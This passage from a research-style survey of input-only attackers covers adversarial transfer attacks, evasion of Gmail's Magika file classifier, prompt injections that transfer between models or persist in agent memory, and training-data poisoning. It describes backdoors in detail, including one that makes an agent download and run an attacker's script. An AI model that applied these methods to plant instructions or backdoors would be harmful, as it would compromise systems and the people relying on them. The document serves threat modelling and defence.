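Other researchers have defined this setting differently. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) had already described a "blind" attacker. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) used a narrower definition than Bose's, in which the attacker has much less data.

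| Definition | Knowledge of the model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, "blind" | No access of any kind | A small labelled set from the same distribution as the training data |
| Bose and colleagues, "no-box" | A class of models that contains it | A reference set similar to the training data |
| Li and colleagues, "no-box" | None | At most a few tens of images from the same subject area, and no model trained on the target's data |

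Even attackers with little data did well in early tests. With 150 labelled digits, Hosseini and colleagues made a separate network give the wrong label they chose 66% of the time, when changes to each image were limited to 10% of the largest possible change. Doubling that limit raised the success rate to 78%. The attacks transferred less well to a traffic-sign classifier trained on Amazon's service.

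Li and colleagues trained each surrogate on no more than 20 images. They taught it to turn every image of one class into the same example picture, which forced it to learn how the classes differed. Attacks built on these surrogates cut the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers to 31.26%. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets were slightly less effective, cutting it to 36.26%.

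The attack reduced the accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. It could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range, about three times the limit in much of the research on images. More training data for the surrogate helped the attacker when the limit was reduced to 8%. The service then recognised 21.85% of the faces if the surrogate had learned from millions of faces, compared with 33.67% if it had not.

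Li's team had argued that ordinary transfer attacks need a large training set. Sun, Zhang and colleagues disputed this in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They attacked only the early layers of an ordinary surrogate, which detect simple features and are similar whatever images the network was trained on. With one image per category, their full method succeeded only about 3% less often than an attack that used the complete training data.

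Keeping the training data secret therefore gave these classifiers little protection. But the attackers edited image files directly, so the success rates apply to someone who can upload a picture, not to someone who can only alter physical objects, for example with tape.

### One attack against a whole class of models

An attacker who knows only that the target belongs to 𝓕 could look for an attack that works on every model in 𝓕. Bose and colleagues treat this as a game between a generator *g*, which alters images, and a classifier *f*, which tries to label the altered images correctly:

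max over *g* of min over *f* in 𝓕 of E[ *ℓ*(*f*(*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*)), *y*) ]

The function *ℓ* measures the classifier's error, *x* is an image with correct label *y*, and *z* is a random value that lets the generator vary its attacks. The generator can't change an image by more than a fixed amount. During training, the classifier learns to resist the current attacks and the generator learns to fool the improved classifier.

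Suppose the generator finds its best strategy, *g\**, and the best classifier in 𝓕 then has an average error of *v*. The target belongs to 𝓕, so its error can't be lower than that of the best classifier:

E[ *ℓ*(*f*ₜ(*g\**(*x*, *y*, *z*)), *y*) ] ≥ *v*

The attacker has this guarantee without seeing the target *f*ₜ. For example, a linear classifier depends heavily on the average image of each class, so the generator shifts every image in a class the same way to bring the two averages closer together. This degrades any reasonable linear classifier, whatever its exact parameters.

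The guarantee may not hold in practice. Training a real neural network may not find *g\**, and the proof that the game has a stable solution doesn't cover networks with a fixed architecture. Even if the guarantee holds, *v* may be low. If 𝓕 contains one very robust classifier, the attacker is guaranteed almost nothing.

The experiments are consistent with this. When the attacker knew the architecture but had a different sample of data, the attack succeeded on 89.5% of MNIST digits and 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images. An existing transfer method scored 89.5% and 84.0%, so the game added little there. It helped more when the attacker had the target's training data but didn't know its architecture. Starting from one common type of network, the game caused errors on 85% to 98% of images across five architectures, compared with 59% to 65% for the existing method. But against a CIFAR-10 model trained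 to resist attacks, it raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

### Sending malware through Gmail

The 2025 study *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested a transfer attack on a live service. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

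Google had published Magika with the same parameters as the copy in Gmail, so the researchers could prepare their attack offline with full knowledge of the model. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time for each of seven common file types, and the files stayed valid.

With Google's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs missed and removed its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Without the extension, however, the recipient's computer might not know how to open the file. One delivery shows the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

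The team also measured how well the attack transferred if Gmail's model differed from the public one. Changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time when the attacker used one surrogate of the same design, trained from a different random starting point. An attacker who trained many surrogates and fooled them all at once did nearly as well as one with the real parameters. Hiding which bytes the model reads didn't stop this attacker, whose success rate rose above 90% with enough surrogates built on different guesses about those bytes.

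Scrambling each file with a secret key before the model read it worked better. The researchers used one round of AES, a standard encryption method. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has added this defence to Gmail. A key is a much smaller secret than a whole model, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle, but replacing this key means retraining the model, because it learned from files scrambled with the old one.

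The 50-byte figure shows how much harder the attack became, but it doesn't limit real attackers. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, and many file formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes. Even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them.

### Transfer between language models

Language models differ from one another much more than two versions of Magika do. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested whether planted instructions prepared on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, would also work on other models. They surrounded each instruction with odd characters, adjusted to make Qwen3-4B more likely to obey. They then tried the attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the planted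 action.

| Model attacked | Attack prepared for one task | Attack prepared for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in preparation | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The attacks kept much of their effect within the Qwen family but mostly failed outside it. Hofer and colleagues then used another language model to write attacks in plain English and revise them based on GPT-5's responses. These attacks succeeded in only 4.5% to 4.7% of runs against GPT-5, but the version written for many tasks succeeded at least once in 30% of test cases over four rounds of preparation.

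The attacks in this comparison differ in style as well as feedback. The researchers didn't prepare plain-English attacks on Qwen and then transfer them to GPT-5, so odd characters may explain part of the failure. They found that fake orders from an authority easily fooled Qwen3-4B but mostly failed against GPT-5. The attacks that fooled GPT-5 usually fitted in with the user's own task.

Other results are mixed. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a string prepared on the open model Vicuna got past GPT-3.5 Turbo's restrictions 82% of the time but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) tested natural-sounding text designed to move an item up a language model's ranking. Text prepared on a Llama model worked almost as well on other open models but much less well on GPT-5.1. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts prepared on open models transferred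 to several closed ones, although the highest success rate on OpenAI's o3-mini was 34%.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used simulated conversations to get models to break their rules. Attacks developed on one open model worked at high rates on closed models from OpenAI and Google. Claude models were more resistant. Opus refused 26 of the 40 attacks outright, and Sonnet refused 25. Among the open models, attacks developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest model resisted many attacks developed on the others.

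Most of these studies tested jailbreaks, where the attacker writes the whole request. With planted text, the model also has a real user's request to follow, so the attack may transfer less well. The models tested are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. The studies give reasonable evidence that a small open model is a poor stand-in for a leading closed one, but they don't show that an attacker who can't query the target is harmless.

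### Rehearsing on the model that a deployment uses

Attackers often don't need a stand-in, because many companies build their assistants on models that anyone can rent. An outsider who has never used the bank's agent can still pay for access to the model it runs on.

Suppose the agent's decision is *a* = *m*(*p*, *o*), where *m* is the rented model, *p* is the bank's private instructions and *o* is what the agent observes. The attacker can query *m* freely but doesn't know *p*, or the state of the world *w* when the agent reads the planted text. They can guess many versions of both and look for

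*u\** = argmax over *u* in *U* of E[ *S*(*m*(*p*, *h*(*w*, *u*))) ]

where *S* is 1 if the decision is the one the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. This is expectation over transformation again, with guesses about the bank's instructions in place of camera angles. The attack no longer has to transfer between models, but it still has to work in a situation that the attacker can only imagine.

There is evidence that an attack can work without first being tried on the target. The attack program in *S1-EC* succeeded on most new tasks after practising on other tasks with the same decision model, although it could read the rules for each new task.

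To test attackers who didn't know the user's task, Hofer and colleagues prepared attacks on office, banking and messaging tasks, then tried them on travel bookings. Against Qwen3-4B, the plain-English attacks worked almost as well as on the original tasks. Against GPT-5, none of them worked on travel bookings, even though the attacker had practised on GPT-5 itself. Using the weaker GPT-5-mini to write the attacks intended for many tasks cut success against Qwen3-4B from 45.2% to 10.7%.

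A company can also fine-tune the rented model. *Snare* (2026) found that strings prepared on a base model stopped working after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. This is encouraging for defenders, but the result again concerns odd strings. Attacks written as ordinary sentences may be more likely to work after fine-tuning.

The software around a model can also make rehearsal less useful. In *Combing for Credentials*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) studied Smart Reply, a feature that suggests answers to emails and messages. Their attacker wanted private data that the model had memorised during training. With direct access to the model, the attacker could place text after the end-of-message marker, and extracted about 15 email addresses with 20 queries. The application removes such markers and adds its own at the end. When the researchers sent the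 closest equivalent through the application, they extracted about one address.

An attack designed for the application extracted 17 of 100 login credentials, compared with 31 for an attacker with direct access, so the application's processing reduced the leak but didn't stop it. The attacker using the application still made up to 20 queries through it, and had also planted messages in the training data, so the attack wasn't input-only.

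### What RAND found

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, are more sceptical about attacks in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they studied whether an enemy could hide a valuable vehicle from US military AI and concluded that such attacks pose less risk than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out. An enemy would often have cheaper and more effective ways to hide the vehicle.

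Zhang and colleagues' own figures suggest that the attacker's limited knowledge of the target was the smaller problem. They attacked a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to guess the architecture, collect separate training data and work without queries still cut it to 18%. They say either result would be enough to disrupt operations, but caution that other models may behave differently.

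The attack was much harder to carry out in the real world. The team had complete knowledge of the detection models, and digital versions of the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. They then put printed patches on a Jeep and along its route and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At realistic surveillance distances, a patch might have to be as big as a football field.

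Hiding a moving vehicle, like hiding a road sign from a car with memory, also requires fooling the system on almost every frame. An attack that worked on 99% of frames would still let the system detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds.

The Jeep experiment is strong evidence that printed patterns are a bad way to hide vehicles from distant cameras. Extra queries wouldn't have made the patches easier to see, so the experiment is only weak evidence that being unable to test an attack first makes it fail. The team left decoys, the counterpart of fake road signs, for future work.

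Attackers may also have options that they don't need to test on the target first. Zhang and colleagues added a cheap metal reflector to each vehicle in simulated radar images, and this lowered the detector's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images restored its score to 56%.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it cites RAND's work for this. It adds that breaking into the system is often more practical, but that requires access an input-only attacker doesn't have. The production cars provide better evidence that untested attacks can fail, because most of the older sign-hiding attacks failed on them.

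### An experiment that would settle the question

The disagreement persists partly because studies vary several things at once. A better experiment would use one real deployment and give several teams the same influence set and goal but different ways to prepare.

| Team | Access while preparing the attack |
|---|---|
| Outsider | Public information only |
| Renter | The same base model, without the company's instructions or software |
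| Owner of a copy | A full copy of the system, without live data |
| Tester | Queries to the deployment itself |

Each team would have to submit its final attacks before anyone tested them on the deployment. The organisers would then run each attack once, without telling the team the result. They would also run harmless inputs and simple handwritten attacks for comparison. They would count harmful actions instead of wrong labels.

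Comparing the outsider's results with the renter's would show how much a shared model helps the attacker. Comparing the renter's results with those of the owner of a copy would show how much protection comes from private instructions and software. The tester's results would show what the other teams lose by having no contact with the deployment.

The experiment would need many attempts, because even if 300 independent attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The experiment would also need to cover many deployments, because attacks that fail on one system may work on another.

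Existing studies cover parts of this design. Hofer and colleagues compared many models, but in simulated tasks. The Gmail researchers varied the surrogate carefully, but demonstrated only one attack delivered through the live service. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the US Department of Defense measure how attacks on its production models depend on the attacker's knowledge.

If attackers who could only rent the underlying model did almost as well as those who could test on the deployed system, the lack of public access to a company's deployment would be little defence. If they did far worse, the company's private instructions and software would be worth protecting, though a leak could suddenly remove that advantage.

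## Where influence on inputs becomes control of the system

A bank can deny outsiders direct access to its agent's code, instructions and stored records. A complainant might still change those records if the agent keeps notes on each case and the complaint text leads it to save something false. "No compromise" can mean that the attacker has no unauthorised control of the target beforehand, or that the attack never produces such control. Tape on a road sign meets both conditions, while the complaint meets the first but may fail the second. The definition of an input-only attacker requires only the first, because it restricts the attacker's means, not the result.

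### Text that works like code

Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker who starts with nothing but text can end with control:

1. Someone who can run their own code on a computer controls it.
2. A language model carries out instructions in ordinary language, much as a computer carries out a program.
3. An assistant that retrieves outside text gives it to the model together with the real instructions.
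4. An outsider whose text the model obeys has therefore run a program on it.

They call the result "full compromise of the model at inference time" and demonstrated it on one of their own test applications. In one test, a model that was already following planted text fetched new commands from the attacker's server before answering each request, so the attacker could change the commands without planting more text. In another, the planted text made the model save part of the attack in a simple memory. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which restarted the attack. The commands only made the model talk like a pirate, and the application's tools returned prepared content, so the tests show how control could work but not how much harm it would do.

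The usual reply is that an attacker who plants text can change which permitted action the model takes but can't give it new permissions. The demonstrations needed tools for fetching web pages and writing to memory. Without them, planted text could still have falsified an answer, but it couldn't have fetched new instructions or survived a reset. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that injections are possible, for example by using several models with different permissions.

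How reassuring this reply is depends on *A*. An attacker who dictated the bank agent's every choice would still gain little from one complaint, because the agent can't refund more than £50. But a coding agent that can run any command on a developer's computer might install programs, copy passwords or rewrite its own instructions. The attacker still has only the model's powers, but those now include nearly everything. An attack that starts with text alone can therefore compromise the system if *A* contains an action that changes a part of it that outsiders can't reach.

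### Influence that the system stores

Saving a note is such an action, and many assistants do it routinely. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, studied attacks that enter in one session and take effect in a later one. Their attacker can use only the interfaces that the system exposes in normal operation. The attacker can't edit the stored state, rewrite what the model reads or force a later session to load anything. The formal condition is

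*π* ⇝ *p*, with *p* in *P*ₛ₊₁

Here *π* is the attacker's content in session *s*, and *P*ₛ₊₁ is everything the system carries into the next session, such as memories and files. The arrow means that the system itself produced *p* from *π*. The agent may have summarised or reworded the content, but the attacker never wrote to storage. By contrast, Xie and colleagues note that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' knowledge bases, assumes the attacker has privileged access to the store.

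The researchers tested five models in 486 cases covering shopping, travel and finance. The agent first received the attacker's request and could save files or memories. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation and started a new session with an innocent request, keeping only what the agent had saved.

| Stage | Average success | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
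| Agent saves the planted content | 77.4% of attempts | The agent refused |
| A later session loads it | 86.3% of saved cases | The agent didn't search its memory |
| It has the effect the attacker wanted | 64.6% of loaded cases | The agent kept to its existing criteria |
| Whole attack | 41.9% of attempts | |

Content that the agent stored in places it always reads reached every later session, while content it had to look up did so only about half the time. Attackers succeeded in planting a false fact in 73.6% of attempts, redirecting an action in 35.5%, and changing the agent's preferences in 6.8%. Four open-source detectors caught at most 14.8% of the attacks on arrival and 36.2% when the stored text reappeared.

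The first session begins with the attacker's request, so these figures apply better to an agent shared by several people than to a personal assistant that happens to read a planted page. The experiment also didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026. But it does show that an attacker can change stored state without having permission to write to it.

Companies already try this for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools had made the method easy to copy. Microsoft's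 count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurs.

These links also make it harder to separate trusted from untrusted text. The company wrote the request, but the assistant receives it as a message from the user. A defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would let it through.

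### Poisoned training data

Poisoning a model during training can have a longer-lasting effect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poisoned data into a training set without breaking into anything.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. A second attack targets the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can add false text to an article just before its turn, and the snapshot will keep it.

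Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the domain method to poison a dataset. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended.

An attacker may need very little poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to give each a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

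The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

The study has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or examine how an attacker would get the documents into the training data.

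Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections as a way in. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the archived web pages they sampled. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived a standard set of filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

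0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who chose pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 posts, if every site accepted them. However, these comments averaged under 40 words and the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Graf and colleagues also simulated the attack instead of posting on live sites.

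Inserting text into a model's training data doesn't guarantee a lasting effect on its behaviour. In one experiment, training on text that favoured one brand over another raised the largest model's preference for that brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

A more dangerous backdoor lasted much better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can change that script at any time without touching the model.

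One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. An attacker using this trigger doesn't have to place anything in the deployed agent's input, because the user's request already contains the trigger.

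Reaching the 92.7% rate took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish backdoor needed. With 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, but that result comes from a single training run with a different trigger. That trigger, a rare string of characters, had reached only 10.5% with the full set of poisoned documents. Nobody has tested the file-path trigger with as few as 2,500. The brand study and the backdoor study also differ in their models, goals and measures, so comparing them doesn't show why one effect faded and the other lasted.

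A backdoor in the weights gives the attacker unauthorised control of part of the target, even if the attacker only posted public text. The agent's permissions still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, restricting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands, because the attack depends on the malicious command running, whatever the trigger was.

### When the attacker breaks in somewhere else

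Some threat models implicitly include a compromise. Munirathinam's list of what the attacker might control includes a tool's reply, which the attacker can craft "by compromising an upstream data source". He then says the threat model covers attackers who use "normal user-facing input channels" and excludes supply-chain risks. An attacker who has to break into a data supplier isn't using a normal user channel, even though the altered reply reaches the assistant in the usual way.

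NIST's terms "resource control" and "training data control" also don't specify whether outsiders could already write to the resource or the data. Carlini and colleagues are more careful and explicitly exclude attacks that exploit a website's vulnerabilities.

The model receives the same text either way, so a test with an altered reply can still measure how it responds. But the difference affects who could carry out the attack and who could prevent it. Suppose the bank's agent also checks a credit agency's records. If testers rewrite those records freely, they are testing an attacker who has broken into the agency, not an ordinary complainant. A failure in that test doesn't show that anyone with a complaint form could cause the same failure.

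### Three tests for the boundary

Three questions separate these cases.

- Did the attacker write only where outsiders may write?
- Does the effect outlast the input?
- Did the attacker have to break into any third party?

"May" means that the attacker has access, even if using it breaks the rules. For example, Wikipedia lets the public edit most articles, although vandalism is against its rules. For the second question, an effect counts only if it changes how the system behaves later. Lasting damage is not enough, because the damage from a car crash also outlasts the tape that caused it.

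| Case | Wrote only where outsiders may write | Effect outlasts the input | Broke into a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on a road sign | Yes | No | No |
| False pulses fired at a lidar | No | No | No |
| Complaint that wins one undeserved refund | Yes | No | No |
| Web page that makes a coding agent install a program | Yes | Yes, until someone removes it | No |
| Injection that an agent saves for a later session | Yes | Yes, until someone deletes it | No |
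| Direct edit of an agent's knowledge base | No | Yes | No |
| "Summarize with AI" link | Yes, but in the user's name | Yes, if the assistant saves it | No |
| Expired domain, timed Wikipedia edit or public comment | Yes | Yes, if training retains it | No |
| Cheap Talk messages during training | Yes | Yes, in what the agent learned | No |
| Tool reply altered by breaking into a supplier | No | Only if the agent stores it | Yes |

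The questions about access and third parties cover how the attack starts, and the question about duration covers how it may end. An attacker can use the same complaint form to get the refund or to plant the saved injection. The refund attack ends with one bad decision, but the saved text can affect other customers' cases after the complainant has gone.

How long an attacker's influence lasts varies. Greshake and colleagues found in tests on Bing's chatbot that an injection usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. A saved injection lasts until somebody finds and deletes it, and removing a backdoor from a model's weights may require retraining the model.

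An input can have a lasting effect without compromising the system. Memory is meant to store outside information, so an assistant that remembers a shop's correct opening hours is working properly. Influence becomes control when the stored text settles something the owner meant to decide, such as which suppliers to trust. False facts are harder to classify because they resemble ordinary lies, yet Xie and colleagues found them the easiest to plant. If the bank's agent saves a false note that a customer has already proved their identity, the next person to use that customer's name may get access without an identity check.

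## How to write a threat model for a deployment the attacker cannot reach

Computer security researchers described attackers with limited reach long before anyone planted instructions for a language model. Two of their standard attacker models are a useful starting point, although one is far too strong for most of the deployments discussed here.

### Precedents from network and web security

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) describes an attacker who controls the whole network. The attacker can read, block or replace any message, and can also exchange messages with anyone as an ordinary user. But they can't break the encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a person's published key but lets only that person decrypt it.

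Such an attacker can still steal secrets. In one example, Alice encrypts a secret for Bob, and Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for whoever appears as the sender. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts the secret for the attacker, who can read it. Some of Dolev and Yao's other attacks work only if Alice starts a conversation at a moment that suits the attacker. She may never do so, but Dolev and Yao still count the protocol as insecure because their definition covers the worst case.

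*Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010) begins with a much weaker "web attacker", who owns a website, can put anything on it and can send requests to other sites, but can't read or forge messages between other people. When somebody visits the site, its scripts run in the visitor's browser with the same limited privileges as any other site's scripts. The paper assumes that people will visit, because attackers can buy traffic. In an earlier study, members of the team bought more than 50,000 advertising impressions for $30.

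The web attacker is much closer to an input-only attacker than the Dolev-Yao attacker is. At a hospital that receives referral letters, the Dolev-Yao attacker could read, block and rewrite every doctor's letters, whereas most outsiders can only send their own. Akhawe and colleagues' "gadget attacker" is closer still. It is a web attacker who can also place limited content on honest websites, such as a link in a blog comment or an image in a forum. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this attacker for AI agents that browse the web. Its attacker can write text in reviews, posts, seller listings and advertisements on an honest site.

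In the web model, the attacker's code stays confined because the browser enforces rules that keep one site's scripts away from another site's data. This doesn't carry over to a language model, which has no such rule, and any text it reads can affect its whole answer. Akhawe and colleagues also assume that users don't mistake the attacker's site for another one, which would be risky to assume about an AI agent.

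### What the statement has to cover

Narisetty and colleagues observe that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. A threat model that covers the following ten items makes such disagreements much less likely.

1. Harm sought. Name the bad outcome and who suffers it. In their formal treatment of network attacks, von Hippel, Vick and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Attacker Synthesis for Distributed Protocols*, define the attacker's goal as breaking a property that the system has when nobody attacks it. The defender should therefore check first that the system has the property.
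2. Channel. Say where the attacker's content enters. Narisetty and colleagues treat stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted, along with web pages and email.
3. What the attacker may write, how often and at what cost. The attacker in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) can add instructions at one marked place in a document or message but can't edit, delete or reorder the original text. An advertising impression in the example above cost less than a tenth of a cent, while a forged medical letter could end a career.
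4. Limits on content. These include length and format, and any person who will read the content before or after the system does.
5. Knowledge. Knowing the system is different from knowing the situation it will be in. Hofer and colleagues put access to the model on one axis and knowledge of the user's task and surroundings on another. Villa and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to work out the task by tracking the user around the web.
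6. Staging access. List the copies, simulators and similar models available for practice.
7. Feedback. Say what the attacker learns after each attempt, how soon and how reliably.
8. Who moves first. Say whether the attacker writes before or after the defender's last change, and whether either side can respond to the other.
9. What the defender trusts. List the parts that the attacker can't change, as Choudhary and colleagues do for computer-use agents.
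10. Success measure. Define an observable event that is as close as possible to the harm.

### A hospital that ranks referral letters

Suppose a hospital's heart clinic receives about 200 referral letters a week from outside doctors. A language model on the hospital's internal network reads each letter in a separate call and scores its urgency. Software sorts the week's letters by score, and staff book appointments from the top of the list.

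The attacker runs a private practice that charges patients for referrals and wants its routine cases seen early. The practice can send letters like any other, but it never sees a score or a ranking. The hospital might write the following threat model.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm sought | A routine case takes one of the week's 20 earliest appointments, and a sicker patient waits longer |
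| Channel | The referral letter, which the practice uploads as a PDF |
| What the attacker may write | The whole letter, up to two pages, about 100 times a year; each letter needs a real patient and a registered doctor's signature |
| Limits on content | The hospital converts an image of each page to text, so the model receives only what is visible on the page; a specialist reads the letter at the appointment |
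| Knowledge | The system's design, its scoring instructions and its defences, but not the other letters that week |
| Staging access | Public models from other developers |
| Feedback | None |
| Who moves first | The hospital fixes the system for six months, and the practice writes its letters afterwards |
| Trusted | The model, the instructions, the conversion and sorting software, the hospital's records and the booking staff |
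| Success measure | The letter ranks in the top 20, although specialists who read the same letter call the case routine |

This statement assumes the practice knows the scoring instructions, because they could leak and the hospital shouldn't have to rely on keeping them secret. The practice doesn't know the other letters, because they don't exist when it writes its own. It therefore can't be sure what score will reach the top 20, which may change from week to week.

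The success measure excludes invented symptoms. If a letter invents chest pain, specialists who read it would also call the case urgent. The harm is the same, but the remedy is to check the patient's records or test results, so the hospital should deal with false symptoms in a separate statement. The measure covers only wording that affects the model's decision but not a doctor's, such as an instruction to the model or a claim that somebody has already triaged the case as urgent.

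Limiting the model's permissions won't prevent this. Villa and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the task's own privileges, such as fake reviews that influence which product an agent buys. They regard fake reviews as a moderation problem that predates web agents. That exclusion is reasonable for a defence that restricts an agent's actions. But a referral letter is supposed to affect its own ranking, so if the hospital made the same exclusion, it would leave out the attack it has most reason to expect.

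### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose the practice's letters also succeed 0.5% of the time.

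If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then in *n* attempts

the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, and

the expected number of successes is *n* · *p*

| Independent attempts at 0.5% | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 0.5 |
| 139 | 50.2% | 0.7 |
| 598 | 95.0% | 3 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

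A letter has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 200 times the cost. If the practice earns £300 from an early appointment, an attempt is worth £1.50 on average, which hardly justifies putting a doctor's registration at risk. The same odds are much more attractive to somebody who can post text on thousands of web pages for almost nothing. The hospital also faces more risk than a single letter poses, because a practice that sends 100 letters in a year has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If one practice near each of 100 hospitals with the same software does this, the 10,000 letters produce about 50 successes.

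The 0.5% figure could be too high or too low for a real deployment. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation before the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call this more permissive than typical real-world conditions. But most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user to count as successes. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts, and many of those failed only because the agent's reply revealed the attack or missed some other requirement. If nobody at the hospital reads an explanation from the model, the practice doesn't need to hide the attack there, and the 1% to 3% range is the better guide. At 2% per letter, the chance that at least one of 100 independent letters succeeds is 87%.

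### Why identical copies are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If 100 hospitals run the same model with the same settings, sending one letter to all of them is much closer to a single attempt, because the copies tend to make the same mistake on the same text.

In the extreme case, a text works on every copy or on none. If an attacker picks a text with a 0.5% chance of working and 10,000 identical copies read it, the expected number of successes is still 50. But a defender who plans for about 50 has a 99.5% chance of seeing none and a 0.5% chance of seeing all 10,000 copies fail at once.

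Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Great Pretender* (2026), on attempts to get models to break their rules, gives each request its own hidden success probability. Applied to letters, let wording *i* succeed with probability *pᵢ*. If the attacker picks one wording at random and sends it *n* times, then

the chance of at least one success is 1 − E[(1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*]

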